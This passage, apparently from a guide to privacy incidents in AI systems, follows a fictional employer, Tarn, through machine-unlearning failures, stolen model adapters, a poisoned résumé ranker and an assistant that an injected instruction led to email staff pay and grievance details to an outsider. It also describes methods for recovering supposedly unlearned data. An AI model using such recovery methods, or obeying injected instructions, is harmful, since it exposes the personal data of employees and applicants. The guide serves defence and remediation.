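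Deletions can also expose people whose records remain. In *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) showed that for certain tasks, an attacker who controls a few records can reconstruct almost the entire data set just by requesting deletions, even if the company retrains perfectly each time. This result doesn't show that every model is vulnerable, but it is a reason not to let outsiders trigger and observe repeated retraining.

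### Whether unlearned data can come back

Hu, Tian and colleagues invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number. They fine-tuned language models until the models had memorised every detail, then applied five unlearning methods to some of those details. After one method, a model answered questions about the postcodes it was meant to forget with nonsense, and the usual test gave the unlearning a perfect score.

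The researchers then restricted the model to letters and digits and picked the least likely character at each position, because reverse training pushes the correct answer to the bottom of the model's ranking. This recovered up to 97% of the supposedly forgotten postcodes. Extracting data from the model that had learned to say "I don't know" was even easier. Under normal questioning, it scored 82% for forgetting years of birth, but only 3% when the researchers restricted it to plausible digits and took the most likely ones. The control model stayed near chance.

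The postcode result is based on only four questions about each of five people, so the exact percentage matters less than the contrast with the control. One method, negative preference optimisation, resisted recovery much better, although a wider search still came closer to the correct postcodes than random guessing. Settings that resisted recovery often made the model less useful.

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) cites research that recovered most unlearned knowledge with a simpler method, sampling answers at random instead of taking the most likely one. Testing a model by asking each question once, with the randomness switched off, can therefore miss a leak that ordinary users would see.

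Unlearned data can also return when a company compresses a model to make it cheaper to run. A common format stores each weight in 4 bits, which allow only 16 values. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) estimates that unlearning shifts each weight of an 8-billion-weight model by about 0.000001, while neighbouring 4-bit values are about 0.00084 apart, so rounding usually cancels the shift. The paper cites earlier work that recovered up to 83% of unlearned knowledge through compression. In the tests on private details by Hu, Tian and colleagues, compression alone recovered little, but it helped when combined with their other methods.

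Newer unlearning methods better resist data recovery through compression. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery after compression. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) also reports low memorisation, although on news articles its score for remembered facts rose by nine points to 29. Compression is only one way to recover data, so neither result shows that the information is gone.

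For now, Tarn should use approximate unlearning only while it retrains the model. It should test the compressed version that employees use, since *DurableUn* (2026) warns that a regulator may audit the full version while the company runs a compressed one.

### What nobody can undo after weights are copied

Tarn can't recall a stolen adapter. Retraining or unlearning changes only Tarn's own copy, and the thief can keep attacking the old one as new methods appear. A court may order a known thief to delete the adapter, and a website may take down a published copy, but Tarn still couldn't be sure that no other copy exists.

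The team can still make some of the contents less useful by replacing passwords that appear in the training data and warning applicants about fraud attempts that mention their old applications, but it can't change a medical history. Tarn should also keep one encrypted copy of the stolen version, separate from its working systems, and repeat the exposure test when a much better attack appears. Without that copy, it could not tell applicants whether their risk had increased. Keeping the copy creates a privacy risk, so the data protection officer should set a date for reviewing the decision.

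A regulator might order Tarn to delete the model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete face recognition models it had developed with users' photos, after accusing it of misleading them about the feature. According to the EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models, EU regulators may order a company to erase a model trained on unlawfully processed data if lesser measures are not enough. Such orders punish or correct a company's own conduct, so a theft alone is unlikely to lead to one. But an investigation into the theft could find that Tarn trained the ranker on applications it should have deleted years earlier.

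An order could also cover backups, the vendor's copies and later versions built from the same adapter. Tarn would need its inventory to find them all, and it should ask the regulator before destroying any copy that investigators still need.

### Repairing decisions and personnel files

Replacing the poisoned ranker doesn't help the people it has already turned down. Suppose the poisoned ranker scored 6,000 applications between April and mid-November, eight of them from Velm graduates. Tarn rescores all 6,000 with the clean ranker, because the attack may have affected groups that nobody has thought to check. Seven of the Velm graduates and 22 other applicants now pass, and 18 people who passed before now fail. Small differences between training runs could explain most of the changes among applicants who didn't attend Velm.

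A recruiter reads all 29 applications that now pass, without seeing the old scores. Tarn invites suitable applicants to interview if the job is still open, and otherwise considers them first for the next similar vacancy. A lawyer should assess whether Tarn owes anyone compensation. The 18 others keep any interview or job they received, since they did nothing wrong. Tarn replaces the false scores in its live records and keeps the originals only in the incident file.

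Pereira's manager can't forget her sick leave, so the repair has to limit how he can use that knowledge. Another manager takes over decisions about her pay, shifts and reviews. HR also re-examines the decisions the original manager has made about her since his first query, and removes any notes based on what he inferred.

Wrong answers from the assistant can cost people money. If it told 37 employees that sick pay ends after ten days, HR should compare their absences with payroll and ask them whether they came back early or took unpaid leave. HR can then restore the pay or leave days.

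When HR corrects a false entry in a personnel file, Article 19 of the GDPR requires Tarn to tell everyone who received the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. That could include the shift office, the payroll vendor and the manager who asked the question. The team also has to correct the assistant's notes, or the assistant may repeat the old entry.

### What to tell staff

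Microsoft advises responders to state what they know, what they suspect and what they are doing about it. Employees also need to know which decisions the incident may have affected and how to get a person to check them. After the email theft, Tarn could tell all staff that the assistant sent pay details of 60 shift planners and summaries of nine employees' grievances to an outsider. It could add that Tarn has contacted the affected employees directly and that the assistant can no longer send email. The message should not name those employees or the recruiter whose account the assistant used.

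The message about a stolen adapter is harder to write, because Tarn can't tell most recipients whether a thief could recover their details. Tarn could write that the ranker was trained on their application, that tests suggest a thief could recover the last employer of about one applicant in 20, and that other details may also be at risk. Telling them "no files were taken" would be misleading, even if the intruder never opened the applicant database.

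Tarn should tell rejected applicants that a fault affected their score and that a recruiter has now read their application, whatever the recruiter decided. It can do this before it knows who changed the decisions. It should not publish the exact wording of an injected instruction until the fix has passed its tests, because employees or other applicants could copy it.
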